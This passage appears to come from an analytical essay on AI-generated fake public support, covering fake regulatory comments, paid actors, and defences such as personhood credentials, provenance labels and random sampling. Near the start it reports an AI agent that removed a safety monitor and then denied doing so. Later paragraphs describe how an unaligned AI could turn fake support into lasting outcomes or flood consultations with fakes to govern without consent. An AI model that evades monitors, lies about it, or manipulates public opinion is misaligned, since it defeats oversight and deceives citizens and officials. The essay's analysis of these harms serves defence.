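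Models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their makers' rules. GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation.

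An honest AI can still help a campaign a lot by finding people who already agree, translating for them and helping them put their own reasons into words. If 10,000 people each read a letter that an AI drafted, agree with it and send it, their support is real. But an official may learn less from those polished letters than from 500 clumsy ones.

### Whether the liar keeps the gain

Real supporters cost more than invented ones. Suppose an honest campaign spends $2 on each conversation, and each conversation makes a person 15 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, an effect within the range found in the British experiments. Each extra signature then costs about $13. A dishonest rival can buy a fake one for 49 cents, the price the broadband campaign paid.

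If each side's share of apparent support depends on its resources multiplied by its effectiveness, a liar with 1% of the resources produces about 22% of the signatures. That share rises to 93% if AI cuts the price of a fake signature to one cent. An honest majority can therefore lose badly to a tiny dishonest minority if officials only count names.

Exposure may also come too late. The net neutrality repeal took effect in June 2018, almost three years before James published her findings. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties, but the repeal stood until the FCC reversed it in 2024. A court struck down that reversal a few months later.

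Something similar happened in New Orleans, where the utility Entergy wanted to build a gas power plant. In 2018 the news site The Lens revealed that some of the plant's supporters at public meetings were actors, many of them paid $60 each. Entergy blamed a contractor. The city council fined the company $5 million but let the plant go ahead.

Exposure does more damage when influence depends on people continuing to believe the lie. A false expert loses her authority once readers find out, and a fake following is worth nothing to an advertiser who knows it is fake. A law, permit or power station won through fake support lasts longer after the deception is exposed. An unaligned AI would therefore do best to turn fake support quickly into something that lasts, so officials have to check that support is real before they decide.

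Honest actors have some advantages. They can use AI to search millions of comments for suspicious patterns and publish what they find. They also don't need to match the number of fakes. In Asch's experiments, where people compared the lengths of lines, one dissenter removed most of the pressure to conform. A few real people who openly disagree may likewise undo much of the effect of a thousand invented ones, though political questions are harder to judge than line lengths.

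Christiano's point that a majority can stop tactics it will not copy applies here too, but a ban on fake accounts only works if they can be detected. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. On a platform with a million real users and 10,000 fakes, it removes 9,000 fakes and 20,000 real people. An honest majority that cares about its members' right to speak can't use such a filter without letting removed users appeal.

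### What each defence proves

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* recommends combining several defences, including continuous detection and records of where content came from. Newton reports that the paper favours "pragmatic mechanisms over voluntary compliance". Other defences check people instead of content.

| Defence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
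| Proof of personhood | One real person is behind each account | Whether that person wrote or believes the message | Some people can't get the proof, and the issuer gains power |
| Provenance label | Which tool or organisation made a file | Where unlabelled files came from | Most devices and platforms have to adopt it |
| Random sample | Roughly what the whole population thinks | What people would say about questions nobody asked | Money and weeks of delay |
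| In-person participation | A human being came | Whether somebody paid them to come | Time and travel, which keep many people away |

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes that trusted organisations give each person one digital credential, which would let them prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Such credentials would have stopped the student from inventing millions of commenters. They would also have made the marketing firms' work harder, because the firms would have needed more than a list of names and addresses.

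People could still rent out their credentials. If they charged $20, a liar with 1% of the resources would produce only about 0.7% of the signatures in the earlier example. The credential works by making the liar pay real people, and a majority with 99% of the money can afford to compete on those terms. The danger is that a government could refuse credentials to its critics.

A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file that shows how the file was made. It can help a newspaper check a photograph of a crowd. It helps much less with written comments, because anyone can copy the words without the label. An honest AI that labels its content also faces whatever penalty audiences attach to AI content, which a dishonest rival can avoid by leaving the label off.

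When officials survey a random sample, they choose whom to ask, so invented supporters cannot add themselves. Officials have to draw the names from a reliable register or list of addresses, and a sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch careless or fake participants. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents could have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

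Ireland combined random selection with in-person meetings. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens chosen to represent the population spent five weekends discussing the country's ban on abortion and recommended loosening it. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Such an assembly takes months, so a government could hold one for only a few decisions.

Attendance alone is weaker evidence, as New Orleans shows, but it is expensive to fake. Each actor cost $60, about 120 times as much as a fake comment to the FCC. For most decisions, surveying a random sample of people seems the best value, but it can't replace petitions and public meetings, because people also need a way to raise problems that officials have not thought to ask about.

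### When people doubt real support

Fake supporters also harm real ones. If 18 million of 22 million comments are fake and an official can't tell which, each comment has an 18% chance of being real, so she may reasonably give a sincere comment less than a fifth of the weight it deserves. The Chartists had the same problem. Even by the clerks' count, they had collected nearly two million signatures, but their opponents used the forgeries as an excuse to ridicule the petition.

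Politicians can take advantage of such doubts. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit was an AI fake, although thousands of people were there and many filmed it. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested false denials in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. Petitions and comments are also written, so people may doubt them more easily than a filmed crowd.

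Faked public comments hurt an honest campaign more than a dishonest one, because real supporters are an honest campaign's main asset. If officials stop reading comments altogether, a dishonest campaign with no supporters loses nothing. An unaligned AI that wanted to govern without consent might even flood every public consultation with obvious fakes, so that nobody could show what people wanted.

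An honest campaign can respond by making its support easy to check. Suppose an official receives a petition with 10,000 names and picks 50 at random to check. If a tenth of the names were fake, the chance that all 50 were real would be about 0.5%. She would have to visit the people or write to them at addresses from an official register, since an AI could answer any telephone number the campaign gave her.
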